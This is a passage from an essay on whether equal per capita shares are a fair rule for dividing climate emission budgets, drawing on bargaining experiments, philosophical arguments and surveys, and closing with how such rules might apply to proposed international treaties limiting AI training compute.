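| Countries A and B | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% |

The two groups disagreed by 15 percentage points when they knew which country was theirs, and hardly at all when they didn't. The disguised versions left out past emissions as well as the countries' names. But if students had thought only about America's larger past emissions, both groups should have asked less of China in the undisguised version, and the Americans asked more. Foreign students in Pittsburgh, who had less of a national stake, put China's fair share at 33.2 per cent, close to the answers about Country B.

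Hiding the countries' names removed the disagreement between the two countries, but individuals still disagreed. Kriss and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen American student and a randomly chosen Chinese student could have reached a deal without either conceding anything. Their index rose from 0.54 to 0.95, where 1 means that half of such pairs are compatible, so the share of compatible pairs rose from about 27 to 48 per cent. The students' shared sense of fairness was not based on equal costs per person, which would have put roughly four-fifths of the burden on China.

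In *What Is Fair?*, Brick and Visser (2015) used a climate game with real money and players from the United States, the EU, China, India and South Africa. Players chose a rule for sharing the burden, first as representatives of their own country and then without knowing which country they would represent. Brick and Visser compared the two sets of choices and concluded that self-interest could explain how Americans and Chinese used rules based on past and future emissions.

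### Negotiating one number or several

If people favour whichever fair rule suits them, giving them fewer things to negotiate may help. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this with 500 participants in Munich, in groups of four, in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*.

Each player could invest money in a common project that benefited everyone, as cuts in emissions do. The players had between 80 and 200 units each. For every unit that anyone invested, players A and B each received 0.4 units, C received 0.8 and D received 0.6. A player therefore always lost money by investing, but the group did best if its members invested 300 units in total.

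The groups negotiated in one of three ways. In the first, each player promised an amount for herself, as governments do under the Paris Agreement. In the second, the players tried to agree on a separate amount for each of them, and any participant could veto the proposal. In the third, each player proposed a single minimum for all, and the lowest proposal bound everyone taking part.

Like a common carbon price, the third format changes what a selfish player wants. If A invests one more unit on her own, she gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. If all four take part and A has made the lowest proposal, raising it by one unit makes everyone invest one more. She gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 units for the one she invests. With three participants she gets back 1.2, which is still a gain, but with two she gets back only 0.8.

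The table shows investment as a percentage of the best total for the group.

| What the players negotiated | Different players, binding promises | Different players, promises not binding | Identical players, binding promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual promises | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| A list of separate amounts | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% | 57% |

Groups that negotiated a list agreed on one only 43 per cent of the time. When they did agree, they promised 87 per cent of the best total, so their main problem was finding a list that everyone would accept. For identical players, equal amounts for all were an obvious choice, and they invested as much under the list format as under the single minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that lists did worse when players differed mainly because there was no focal point. The comparison supports this less clearly than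 they suggest, because the gap closed mostly through a fall in the single minimum's result, from 83 per cent among differing players to 57 per cent among identical ones, while lists improved by only 10 points. The rules also favoured the single minimum, because it could not end in disagreement.

The single minimum was equal only in the amount it required of each player. If each player invested 75 units, A and B gained 45 units each, D gained 105 and C gained 165. D invested nearly all his money, while A kept more than half of hers. Players accepted this, but the experimenters had chosen the format for them. Governments would first have to agree on what to make uniform, and if A had been able to negotiate that, she might well have asked for contributions in proportion to benefits. If governments could agree on equal per capita shares, they would also have only one number left to negotiate,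 the total.

### Why self-interested parties appeal to fairness

In their 2007 paper, Lange and colleagues treat fairness arguments as a source of bargaining power. Each party pulls the division towards itself with a force equal to

bargaining power ÷ its share + support for the principle × (its share under the principle − its share).

The talks settle where the forces are equal. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a bargaining power of 1. Without any principle to appeal to, they split the money evenly. Now suppose there is a principle that would give Ann three-quarters, and that its support is 9 on the model's arbitrary scale. She ends up with two-thirds, because the forces are then

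Ann: 1 ÷ 2/3 + 9 × (3/4 − 2/3) = 2.25

Ben: 1 ÷ 1/3 + 9 × (1/4 − 1/3) = 2.25.

Ann gets more than she would through power alone but less than the principle would give her. The model also implies that a party can gain by supporting several principles at once.

The model assumes that fairness arguments carry weight and does not explain why. They may work because somebody cares about fairness, but the theory of focal points suggests that they could work even among people who are all known to be indifferent to it. Ben may give way because the principle marks a line at which he expects Ann to hold out, even if neither of them thinks the principle is just. But a round number would serve that purpose equally well, and before Kyoto several governments took the trouble to defend their preferred criteria in impartial terms, which suggests that somebody did care about fairness. Self-serving bias also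 suggests that people care somewhat, since someone who didn't would have no need to convince herself that her side's rule was fair.

Fairness may still influence the talks even though interest predicts which kind of equality a party invokes. A delegate may choose the principle that suits her interests, but need a principle at all because other people care about fairness. Those people may be other delegates, or voters at home or in other countries.

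### What voters say

Many voters in rich countries say they would accept a policy much like equal per capita shares. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries, which asked about a "Global Climate Scheme" in which a worldwide carbon price would pay for equal cash transfers. In slides about the project, Fabre (2023) called "an equal cash transfer for all human adults" a simple focal point, and put the amount at $30 to $50 a month. The scheme is roughly equivalent to equal per capita shares with trading, although counting only adults makes it slightly worse for countries with many children.

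A majority supported the scheme across the 20 countries. In further surveys of 8,000 people in 2023, three-quarters of Europeans and half of Americans supported it, and Fabre and colleagues found that these supporters understood it would cost them money. Several experiments suggested that the support was sincere; for example, people preferred political programmes that included the scheme over those that did not. According to Global Government Forum's *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (2025), there was also broad support for a global carbon budget that countries would divide into tradable shares.

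These results are hard to explain by self-interest, but they don't show that people believe in equal rights to the atmosphere. People could support the scheme because it would reduce poverty or slow climate change, even if they would prefer larger transfers to the poor. CNRS News's percentages for individual countries leave out people with no opinion, which makes support look higher. Survey respondents also don't have to pay anything when they express support, even if the question mentions a cost.

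Evidence on the choice between rival rules is more mixed. Kesternich and colleagues describe a study in which 400 Swedes chose among rules after seeing what each would cost their own household. The Swedes preferred equal emissions per head, although it was more expensive for them, and hiding the names of the countries made no significant difference. But in a 2009 survey, Americans favoured charging countries for current emissions and Chinese respondents favoured counting past ones, both in line with their own interests.

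Expectations seem to matter to voters as well. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre 2025), a later survey, found that most people in every country accepted nearly all the global policies it tested. It also gave some respondents information about the policies, and found that seeing a policy as likely increased support for it. This effect fits the coordination explanation. If people had only wanted to feel generous at no cost, a greater chance of having to pay should have reduced their support. The effect may also explain why a policy that most voters say they accept can remain on the margins of politics, because voters have little reason to think a policy likely if hardly any politician proposes it.

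## Whether the bargaining explanation undercuts the claim of justice

Fabre found that voters support a global policy more when they think it likely. An opponent of equal per capita shares could use this finding to argue that people favour equal shares because an equal division is the one everybody notices, and that they mistake being noticeable for being fair. The strength of this objection depends on what other reasons there are for equal shares, since a claim with good reasons behind it doesn't need popular support.

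### Three reasons for equal shares

Some philosophers argue for equal shares from the premise that all people have equal worth. Nobody earned the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, and being born in Houston instead of Dhaka doesn't raise anyone's moral standing. If emissions help people meet their needs, everyone has the same claim to them. Most ethical traditions accept that premise of equal worth, so a treaty based on it would not impose one culture's values on the others.

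Equal worth does not by itself imply equal shares. Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, accepts that everyone is entitled to equal dignity and respect, but thinks other goods can be distributed unequally if this is compatible with that entitlement. Whether an unequal share is insulting depends on the reason for it. Someone who breaks a thing and expects another person to clean it up treats that person as a servant, but a pensioner in northern Norway who gets a larger emissions allowance to heat her home does not treat anyone in Kenya that way.

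Another argument, about ownership, starts from John Locke's view that a person could take things from nature so long as he left "enough, and as good" for others. Left-libertarians, who combine strong individual rights with equal claims to nature, often read this as limiting each person to an equal share. The limit applies whether the atmosphere belongs to everybody or to nobody, since Locke was describing how people may use unowned things. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) describes how Steve Vanderheiden adapted the argument to the climate. Governments may claim the oil under their land, but the atmosphere is outside every country's borders.

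Locke also thought that people who came too late to claim land had no complaint if they were better off anyway. He wrote that an English day labourer was better fed, housed and clothed than a king in America. Rich countries could likewise say that their early emissions made possible medicines and machines that now benefit everyone. Shue replies that poor countries had to buy most of these things, often by going into debt, so the benefits do not make up for those emissions.

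The most familiar argument rests on the presumption that only unequal treatment needs a reason. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the philosopher Peter Singer compares the atmosphere to a cake for eight people, each of whom would like a quarter of it. He calls equal shares the "most obviously fair" division. By that standard, he says, the United States, Canada and Australia were taking about five times their share and European countries more than twice theirs.

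In *Aristotelian Society Synopses II*, Isaiah Berlin (1961) summarised his essay on equality, which examined the presumption that equal division needs no special reason. If he divides a cake among ten people, giving each a tenth seems "self-evidently" right, and only other divisions need special reasons. But he thought this depended on valuing rules and equality for their own sake. In the radio interview *Equality, Liberty and Variety*, Berlin (1974) denied that reason alone requires equal treatment. A rule that sends everyone with red hair to prison treats all red-haired people equally.

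The red-haired prisoners show that the presumption does not settle which people or things belong in the same class. Any rule treats members of its chosen class alike. The equal-percentage rule treats every tonne of present emissions alike, and parity treats every state alike. Someone who wants equal shares per person must first show that persons are the right class. Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about the maxim that people should be treated alike. Nobody wants it to apply in all circumstances, and once we allow exceptions, it soon requires only a general reason for each difference in treatment, which the defenders of every rival rule believe they have.

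Berlin considered equality an ultimate end, something people want for its own sake, like love or art. On this view, equal shares need no further defence, but equality may have to give way to people's other ultimate ends.

Utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, can defend the presumption without treating equality as an end. The economist Abba Lerner gave the general argument in 1944. Suppose two people share 100 units. One gets a benefit of √x from x units and the other gets 2√x, so each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. If we know which person benefits more, the best division gives that person 80 units, for a total benefit of 22.4. If we don't know and pick someone at random to receive 80, the total is 22.4 half the time and 17.9 the other half, or about 20.1 on average. An equal split gives 21.2 for certain, so it is the best choice only while we don't know who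 benefits more.

Singer's case for equal per capita shares was partly practical. In *One World* (2002), he supported the rule because it was simple enough to serve as a political compromise and seemed likely to increase total welfare. He proposed using United Nations projections of each country's population in 2050, so that no government could gain by encouraging births. Caney notes that Singer also had a practical reason for setting past emissions aside, which was that he hoped this would make agreement easier. One of the best-known philosophical defences of equal shares therefore relies partly on their being a good focal point, although governments have since shown little interest in the compromise.

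### Dividing one good on its own

Caney favours global equality but thinks it is a mistake to apply it to emissions alone. Egalitarians disagree about whether people should have equal welfare, resources or opportunities, but they all care about each person's total rather than equal amounts of every item. Someone with fewer emission permits can be equally well off if she has more of other things.

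The ownership argument has the same problem, because the atmosphere is only one of the things outside national borders. Caney's list also includes minerals on the deep seabed, fish in the open ocean, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. If everybody owns all of these equally, each person should get an equal share of their combined value, so a country could have more of the fish and less of the atmosphere.

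Some goods do seem to need their own rule of distribution. The economist James Tobin gave the vote as an example. We would not let one citizen have fewer votes in return for a higher income, because equal votes express equal status. Caney thinks that emissions are more like holidays or restaurant meals, which have no such meaning. But if a treaty let each American emit four times as much as each Indian, many Indians would probably take it as a statement about their status. Vajpayee did connect equal rights to the atmosphere with democracy. Even then, emissions would resemble votes only because people had come to see them that way.

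Caney also points out that permits are useful only for what people can do with them. Suppose A may emit 1 tonne and B only 0.75, but B's government has improved his energy efficiency so that he gets as much energy as A. B has lost nothing by having fewer permits, and the same would be true if he got the rest of his energy from a hydroelectric dam. People need warmth, food and transport, and how much they must emit to get them varies from place to place.

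Supporters of equal per capita shares reply that they never meant theirs to be the only rule. Other policies can deal with poverty, and money is a better tool for that than permits. They also argue that negotiators would never finish if they had to settle all of global justice first. Caney answers that negotiators could agree on something less ambitious, such as meeting everyone's basic needs, and take that into account when they divide emissions. Brazil, South Africa, India and China have insisted that needs should count. He adds that if countries can sell all their permits, a treaty that hands out permits is in effect handing out money, and it is hard to see why this money should have a special rule.

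Caney's objection seems to me correct against anyone who thinks equal emissions are a basic right. It is less effective against someone who proposes equal shares as a default because negotiators cannot agree on a full theory of justice. But the case for that default is that people could agree on it, which is a claim about coordination.

The choice of a population date raises a similar doubt. Supporters often want to base each country's share on its population at a single date, to avoid rewarding population growth. If one country then grows by half while the others stay the same size, each of its inhabitants gets two-thirds of what people elsewhere get, even though children born there have done nothing to deserve less. This should trouble anyone who thinks each person has a right to an equal share, but not necessarily someone who only wants a workable formula.

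Equal treatment can also leave some people with too little. Shue imagines three parties with 90, 30 and 9 units who must each contribute a third of what they have. If a unit is worth $100 a year, the poorest party is left with $600, but it needs $750 to survive. Flat rates, he writes, "appear misleadingly fair in the abstract" because people look at the rate and not at what each party has left. His example applies most directly to the equal-percentage rule, but equal per capita shares could have the same effect in a cold country whose only fuel is coal. Vanderheiden proposes covering everyone's subsistence emissions first and dividing only the rest equally.

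### Posner and Sunstein's objections

The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein made a more practical case against the rule in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* (2009). They argued that the rule is badly targeted if its purpose is to help poor people, because it allocates permits by population, not poverty. A poor country that is likely to suffer badly from climate change gets few permits if it has few people, while a populous country gets many even if much of its population is well off. In their view, rich countries that wanted to help would do better to give money to the people who need it most.

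This is a good reply to someone who defends equal shares as a way of increasing welfare, but not to someone who thinks equal shares are owed. If you have borrowed $10 from each of two friends, you owe both of them the money, even if one is poorer and repaying both is a crude way to fight poverty.

Posner and Sunstein also objected that the permits would go to governments, which might not pass on the benefits. An autocrat could sell his people's permits and keep the proceeds. This is a serious problem, but it affects every treaty that gives something valuable to states. A treaty could also pay individuals directly, as in the Global Climate Scheme that Fabre and colleagues asked voters about. Caney treats unreliable governments as a problem of policy design, which is a separate question from what their citizens should have received.

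Their third objection was that the United States would have to pay so much that it would never agree. The record of the climate talks mostly supports this prediction. But refusing to pay does not remove an obligation, so the objection works only against people who, like Singer, recommend the rule because it is feasible.

### The debunking argument

None of these objections depends on why people like equal shares. Philosophers use the term "debunking" for arguments that try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to equal per capita shares, the argument goes:

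1. People support equal per capita shares because an equal division is conspicuous.
2. What makes a division conspicuous has nothing to do with what people are owed.
3. So people would support equal shares whether or not they were owed, and their support is no evidence of an entitlement.

The experiments do not show that conspicuousness explains all of the support. When there was nothing to coordinate, 20 to 30 per cent of people still gave a stranger exactly half. Swedes in one survey chose equal emissions per head after seeing that another rule would cost them less.

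Explaining why people agree to a division also doesn't necessarily explain why they believe it is fair. A player who accepts £5 because she expects her partner to hold out for it may have no opinion about whether £5 is fair. To debunk the belief that a division is fair, one has to show that conspicuousness produces the belief as well as the agreement. The best evidence of this is that Evers's participants, who had nobody to bargain with, judged the same fines differently depending on whether they read them in days or in euros.

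The evidence is also mixed on whether conspicuousness is unrelated to what people are owed. Days and euros are a bad guide to justice, and so is the custom of saying heads before tails. But Roth's players noticed inequality in money while ignoring it in chips, so they apparently found an inequality conspicuous when it mattered. People may be fairly reliable at noticing that nobody has a better claim than anyone else, but unreliable at choosing what to equalise. If so, the debunking argument does little to weaken the belief that countries should share the atmosphere equally in some sense, but it does more to weaken the belief that emissions per person is the right unit.

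Suppose, though, that both premises are true. What follows is a conclusion about evidence, which we can write in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this much support if equal shares are owed ÷ chance of this much support if they are not).

Someone who starts at even odds that people are entitled to equal shares, and then learns that equal shares are popular, should compare how likely that support would be with and without an entitlement. If an equal division would attract support anyway because it is conspicuous, both chances might be 80 per cent. Their ratio is then 1, so her odds stay even. If the chance of support without an entitlement were only 40 per cent, her odds would rise to 2 to 1. In neither case does learning of the support make her less confident that the entitlement exists.

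The bargaining explanation therefore cannot show that there is no entitlement to equal shares. If a man guesses that a jar contains 500 sweets because 500 is a round number, he has a poor reason for his guess. We should ignore it, but we should not conclude that the jar contains some other number. We would have to count the sweets to find out, just as we have to examine the arguments about ownership, needs and worth to find out whether people are entitled to equal shares.

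The debunking argument is strongest where philosophers appeal to what seems obvious, as Singer does with the cake. It is weaker against an argument from Locke's condition, unless people accept that condition only because equal shares come so easily to mind. It also applies to the rival rules. Equal-percentage cuts stand out whenever delegates have a table of present emissions in front of them, and self-interest explains much of the support for the other rivals. Applied consistently, the argument reduces confidence in all the rules to some extent and gives no reason to prefer equal-percentage cuts.

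### Conspicuous because it is fair

One reply is that the debunker reverses cause and effect. Parents teach children to share equally long before the children bargain with strangers, so equality may stand out to adults because they already think it fair. Schelling allowed for this when he said that a moral standard could guide people who could not talk to each other.

Equal shares may plausibly stand out because people already think them fair, but why do people think so? Their support is evidence that equal shares are just if they saw a good reason for equality, but not if their ancestors fell into the habit as the evolutionary models describe. Researchers could test part of this explanation with a task in which fairness has no role, such as asking two players to mark the same point on a metre-long line to win a joint prize. If players choose the middle about as often as Schelling's respondents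 chose $50, equal halves must be conspicuous for reasons other than fairness.

A different reply starts from how closely Berlin and Schelling agree. Berlin says it is natural to give each of seven children a seventh of a cake if we know only their age and their liking for cake. Schelling thought a 50–50 split seemed fair only when nobody had information that counted against it. In both cases the people have no known differences, so Berlin's egalitarian has no reason to favour anyone and Schelling's bargainers see no clue pointing to another division. Because a reason to favour someone is different from a clue to another division, the two accounts no longer agree once the parties know more.

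| What the parties know | What someone who presumes equality should do | What someone trying to coordinate should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that distinguishes them | Divide equally | Divide equally |
| An irrelevant custom that favours one side, such as saying heads before tails | Ignore it | Follow it |
| A relevant fact that only one of them knows | Reveal it and adjust the shares | Divide equally |
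| Many relevant facts and no obvious way to combine them | Try to weigh them | Divide equally |

In each of the last three situations, most people in the experiments did what the right-hand column suggests. Schelling's players followed the custom about heads and tails, even when it cost them the larger prize. Most of Roth and Murnighan's $20 players kept quiet about their prize. When Schelling added details about family size to his tax problem, most people went back to an equal split. This supports the coordination explanation of how people bargain, but it does not refute the presumption, which is about what people should do.

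The table also shows why neither account supports equal per capita emissions as strongly as it supports equal slices of cake. Governments know a great deal about one another, including incomes, past emissions, winter temperatures and access to clean energy. Some of these facts look like reasons for unequal shares. Someone who relies on the presumption therefore has to defend equal shares by arguing that these facts are irrelevant or cancel out.

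### Justice as a convention

Some philosophers and economists would reject the debunking argument because they think justice itself consists of conventions. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people come to respect one another's property as two men rowing a boat fall into the same rhythm, without promising anything. Each person leaves other people's possessions alone because he expects the same in return. Hume thought the rules they adopt depend partly on the connections the imagination makes between people and things.

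More than two centuries before Schelling, Hume described a contest between two focal points. Two groups of Greek colonists hear of an abandoned city, and each sends a messenger to claim it. The messengers race, and the slower one, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear into the gate before his rival arrives. Hume thought nobody could decide which group owned the city, because the answer depended on the imagination, which had no precise standard for such a case.

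Ken Binmore, who ran the experiment with lottery tickets, developed a modern version of this view in *Natural Justice* (2005). Societies can settle into many stable arrangements, and he thinks our sense of fairness evolved as a way to choose one without a fight. Robert Sugden, co-author of several of the bargaining experiments, explained in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) how a convention can become an obligation. People who follow a rule usually want those they deal with to follow it too, and resent them if they don't. Sugden concluded that each person ought to follow such a rule as long as the others do.

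On this view, conspicuousness can affect what people are owed, because a conspicuous division can become the rule that people live by, and they then owe it to one another to follow it. British drivers, for example, have a real duty to keep left, even though the rule arose by historical accident.

This reply requires conventionalists to give up the idea of an entitlement that holds whether or not anyone agrees to it. It also makes it harder for them to criticise a bad convention. In the example where greens by custom take 7 units of 10 and yellows take 3, a conventionalist can say that the yellows would prefer a different custom and may be able to bring one about, but she cannot easily say that the present one wrongs them. Many people will think it obviously does, and will take this as a reason to doubt that justice is only convention.

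The view doesn't help India's case much either. Governments have never made a practice of equal per capita emissions, so by Sugden's test they have no duty yet to keep to them. Hume thought that when people first agreed on rules of property, the natural rule was for everybody to keep what he already had, which is close to the equal-percentage rule. A conventionalist who supports equal shares has to argue that governments should create that convention, and she needs a separate reason for it, such as that it would leave most people better off.

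### What evidence would favour each view

Evidence can show whether supporters of equal shares believe people are entitled to them, though it can't settle whether people are. Those who think everyone owns the commons equally should also want equal shares of the seabed and of satellite orbits, and should want newborn children to be counted. Governments have not been consistent. Their plan for satellite orbits, for example, is not based on population. Ordinary supporters might be more consistent, and it would be easy to ask them.

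If the conventionalists are right, people's sense of fairness should follow practice. Binmore's students gave this some support, though more clearly as groups than as individuals. A stricter test would compare people who had lived for years under different rules for sharing something like irrigation water. If those used to an equal-percentage rule resented violations of it as much as others resented violations of equal shares, that would support Hume. If people everywhere complained about the unequal shares under the percentage rule, including those who had grown up with it and did well from it, they would seem to have a standard independent of custom.

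Researchers could test how much conspicuousness matters by randomly giving delegates different background tables, some showing emissions per head and others showing changes since a base year. They could then ask each delegate privately which division is fair and which division the other delegates will expect. If the choice of table changed only the answers about expectations, conspicuousness would be helping delegates to coordinate without affecting their moral views. If it changed both answers, the first step of the debunking argument would have better support than it has now.

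### What changes if equal shares are only a convention

The biggest practical difference concerns past emissions. In the earlier example of cumulative budgets, country A owed the others 8,200 units because it had already used more than its equal share. If equal shares bind only those who have adopted them, A broke no rule and has no such debt, though it could still owe something for the damage. Shue argues that countries that grew rich by imposing harm on others should now carry a larger burden, and that they are responsible even if they acted in ignorance, although they should not be punished for it. His argument does not require that everyone had a right to emit the same amount. But what A owes would then depend on how much harm it did and how much it gained, not on how far it exceeded an equal share.

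Whether people are entitled to equal shares also affects the status of a compromise. A treaty halfway between equal per capita shares and the equal-percentage rule would give country C 280 units, 200 fewer than its equal share of 480. If C's people are entitled to 480, they have accepted less than they were owed, perhaps because they had no better choice, and a later government could fairly ask to reopen the question. If they have no such entitlement, C made an ordinary bargain and should keep to it.

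Who may sell a share also matters. A government can sell the permits it holds under a treaty if the treaty allows it, but if those permits belong by right to its citizens, it is selling something it only holds in trust for them. Caney notes that Shue has argued for making some emission rights impossible to sell, because governments can't always be trusted to protect the people who depend on them.

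The two views differ on what a country should do before there is a treaty. If everyone has a right to an equal share, a country that uses more should cut back now, whatever other countries do. Under Sugden's principle, a country has to follow the rule only if the others do, so one that cuts its emissions to an equal share on its own does more than justice requires.

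## Proposing equal shares in talks on limits to AI

No treaty limits how much computing a country may use to train AI, so no rule for dividing such a limit has become customary. A government that wanted equal per capita shares could propose them before a rival rule became established. But the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have so far discussed only measures that don't involve dividing a total among countries.

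### What governments were discussing in late 2026

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported in September that the U.S. and Chinese governments had held talks on AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They planned to share methods of testing AI in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

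On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that would control or stifle AI, according to Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on preventing AI security risks. China's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, as noted in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

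The clearest result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Like "no gas", this rule is a uniform ceiling. But Bessent also described it as applying to "major" military actions, and the two armies could disagree about which actions are major.

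The two countries are still competing. That week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other countries are not included in these talks. They can raise their concerns in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 so that all its members could exchange views.

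### What the draft treaties make equal

Researchers have drafted agreements that set specific limits on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Miotti (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose the same limit for new training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans before people know how to control it.

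| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | AI systems above 10^24 FLOP | New training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Allowed under supervision | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| United States and China | The same obligations as everyone else | First members of the council that governs the agreement |
| Other countries | Good-faith efforts to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide | Security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with possible sanctions for those who refuse to join |

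Both limits are uniform ceilings. They apply to each model separately, and a country's population makes no difference to what it may train.

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control because no halt could work without them. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries paused. They want a small council so that it can change the agreement quickly, though it could admit other states with significant power over AI. Countries would thus face the same limits on training without having an equal say in decisions. Miotti gives neither country a special role in setting the limits, but would have governments report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

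The ceilings are also less equal than they look, because some companies have already trained models above them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so a company that already had a large model could keep benefiting from it, while a latecomer could not train an equivalent. Like the equal-percentage rule, this protects what present users have. Miotti's text is stricter because it bans developing, possessing and using systems above the limit. For a country with no large models of its own, this difference may matter more than the exact limit.

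A similar distinction kept India out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory and built its own.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Each country's own allowance would then be zero, so countries would not have to agree on shares of a total. The members would still have to divide what the institution produced. Hausenloy and colleagues want them to do so "equitably", but that word is as vague here as it is in the climate talks.

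### Whether there is a total to divide

An equal per capita share has to be a share of a limited total. A ceiling on each model does not limit a country's total, since a country with enough chips could train a thousand models just below the ceiling.

Climate negotiators have a total amount of emissions to divide because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But the people who drafted these AI agreements worry mainly about single models becoming too capable. In their view, one model trained with 10^26 FLOP is far more dangerous than a hundred models trained with 10^24 each, although the total compute is the same.

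If governments nevertheless capped the world's training at 10^26 FLOP a year and divided it by population, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to train a single model at 18 times the 10^24 limit in both drafts. Iceland would get about 5 × 10^21, half the amount at which Scher and colleagues would start to supervise training. A country would need about 83 million people to train one model at the limit each year, and only about 20 countries are that large.

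Governments could prevent the dangerous training run by combining equal shares with a ceiling on each model. The shares would then determine only how many permitted models each country could train, so they would add little to safety.

Shares would matter more if governments limited the number of chips, or the computing used to run AI. Scher and colleagues think that if anyone trained a model whose use could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Computing hours are also much easier to divide into small shares than training runs.

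Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computing if technical progress continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would achieve in a little over four years what takes 10^24 now. Miotti provides for a conference at least once a year to review the limit. Governments would have only one number to revise under a uniform ceiling. They could also shrink equal shares in proportion, but each revision would give a dissatisfied government a chance to question the formula.

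### What the largest users would accept

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the group's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. These figures are a rough guide, because the dataset covered only a small part of the world's total and the shares have probably changed since. The table applies four rules to a total of 100 units.

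| Rule | United States | China | All other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present shares | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Parity between the two powers, with the others unchanged | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Equal per capita shares | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| Parity among the 193 UN members | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 |

Computing per head in the United States is about 18 times the world average, so under equal per capita shares the country would have to give up about 94 per cent of its computing even if the world's total stayed the same. Its emissions per head were only a little over four times the world average when Toman and Burtraw judged equal shares too costly for rich countries to accept.

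China's position is much like that of country B in the earlier example. Its share of computing is close to its share of population, so it would gain little from equal per capita shares, but parity with the United States would triple its share. If governments tend to invoke the kind of equality that serves their interests, China should prefer parity, whatever it says on behalf of developing countries.

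The American position could change if its leaders became afraid of what would happen without an agreement. Suppose they count each per cent of the world's computing as one point, and think that failure carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that an agreement would prevent. If they regard that catastrophe as a loss of L points, they prefer equal per capita shares to failure when

4 > 75 − 0.1 × L,

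which is true if L is above 710. The catastrophe would have to seem about seven times as bad as losing all the computing in the world, and human extinction presumably would.

But leaders who believed this would prefer parity with China or a uniform ceiling to equal per capita shares, provided it prevented the catastrophe as reliably. Fear would also make populous countries willing to accept a small share. It would therefore increase the number of divisions that countries could agree on, without favouring equal per capita shares over the others.

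American officials do not currently reason this way. Bessent treats the American lead as a protection, so he would expect the country to be less safe under an agreement that gave it up. On his view, equal per capita shares of computing are far outside the range of agreement.

### Which rule stands out

A uniform ceiling is probably the most conspicuous rule for training. It needs only one number, and lawmakers are used to such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set extra duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a California law of 2025 used 10^26. Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment also gives some reason to expect one common number to work better than separate ones.

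A ceiling can also make small violations harder to excuse. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, any unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a government that went slightly over could not argue that the excess was too small to matter.

Still, 10^24 lacks zero's main advantage, because negotiators can ask why the limit should not be higher. Each higher power of ten is another place to stop, so a delegate who gives up 10^24 can plausibly refuse to go above 10^25. The two drafts agree on 10^24, but Scher and colleagues cite the MAGIC paper, which Miotti co-wrote, so they may not have reached the number independently.

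The choice of ceiling would also favour some countries. A country with little computing power has a reason to want a low ceiling, because it removes more of the leaders' advantage. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict leading companies in both China and the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the American gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so neither company could have trained its model under that limit.

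Negotiators would also have to agree on how to count computation. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train models with shorter numbers, which chips can process faster. The drafters of New START faced a similar problem when they had to decide how to count a bomber.

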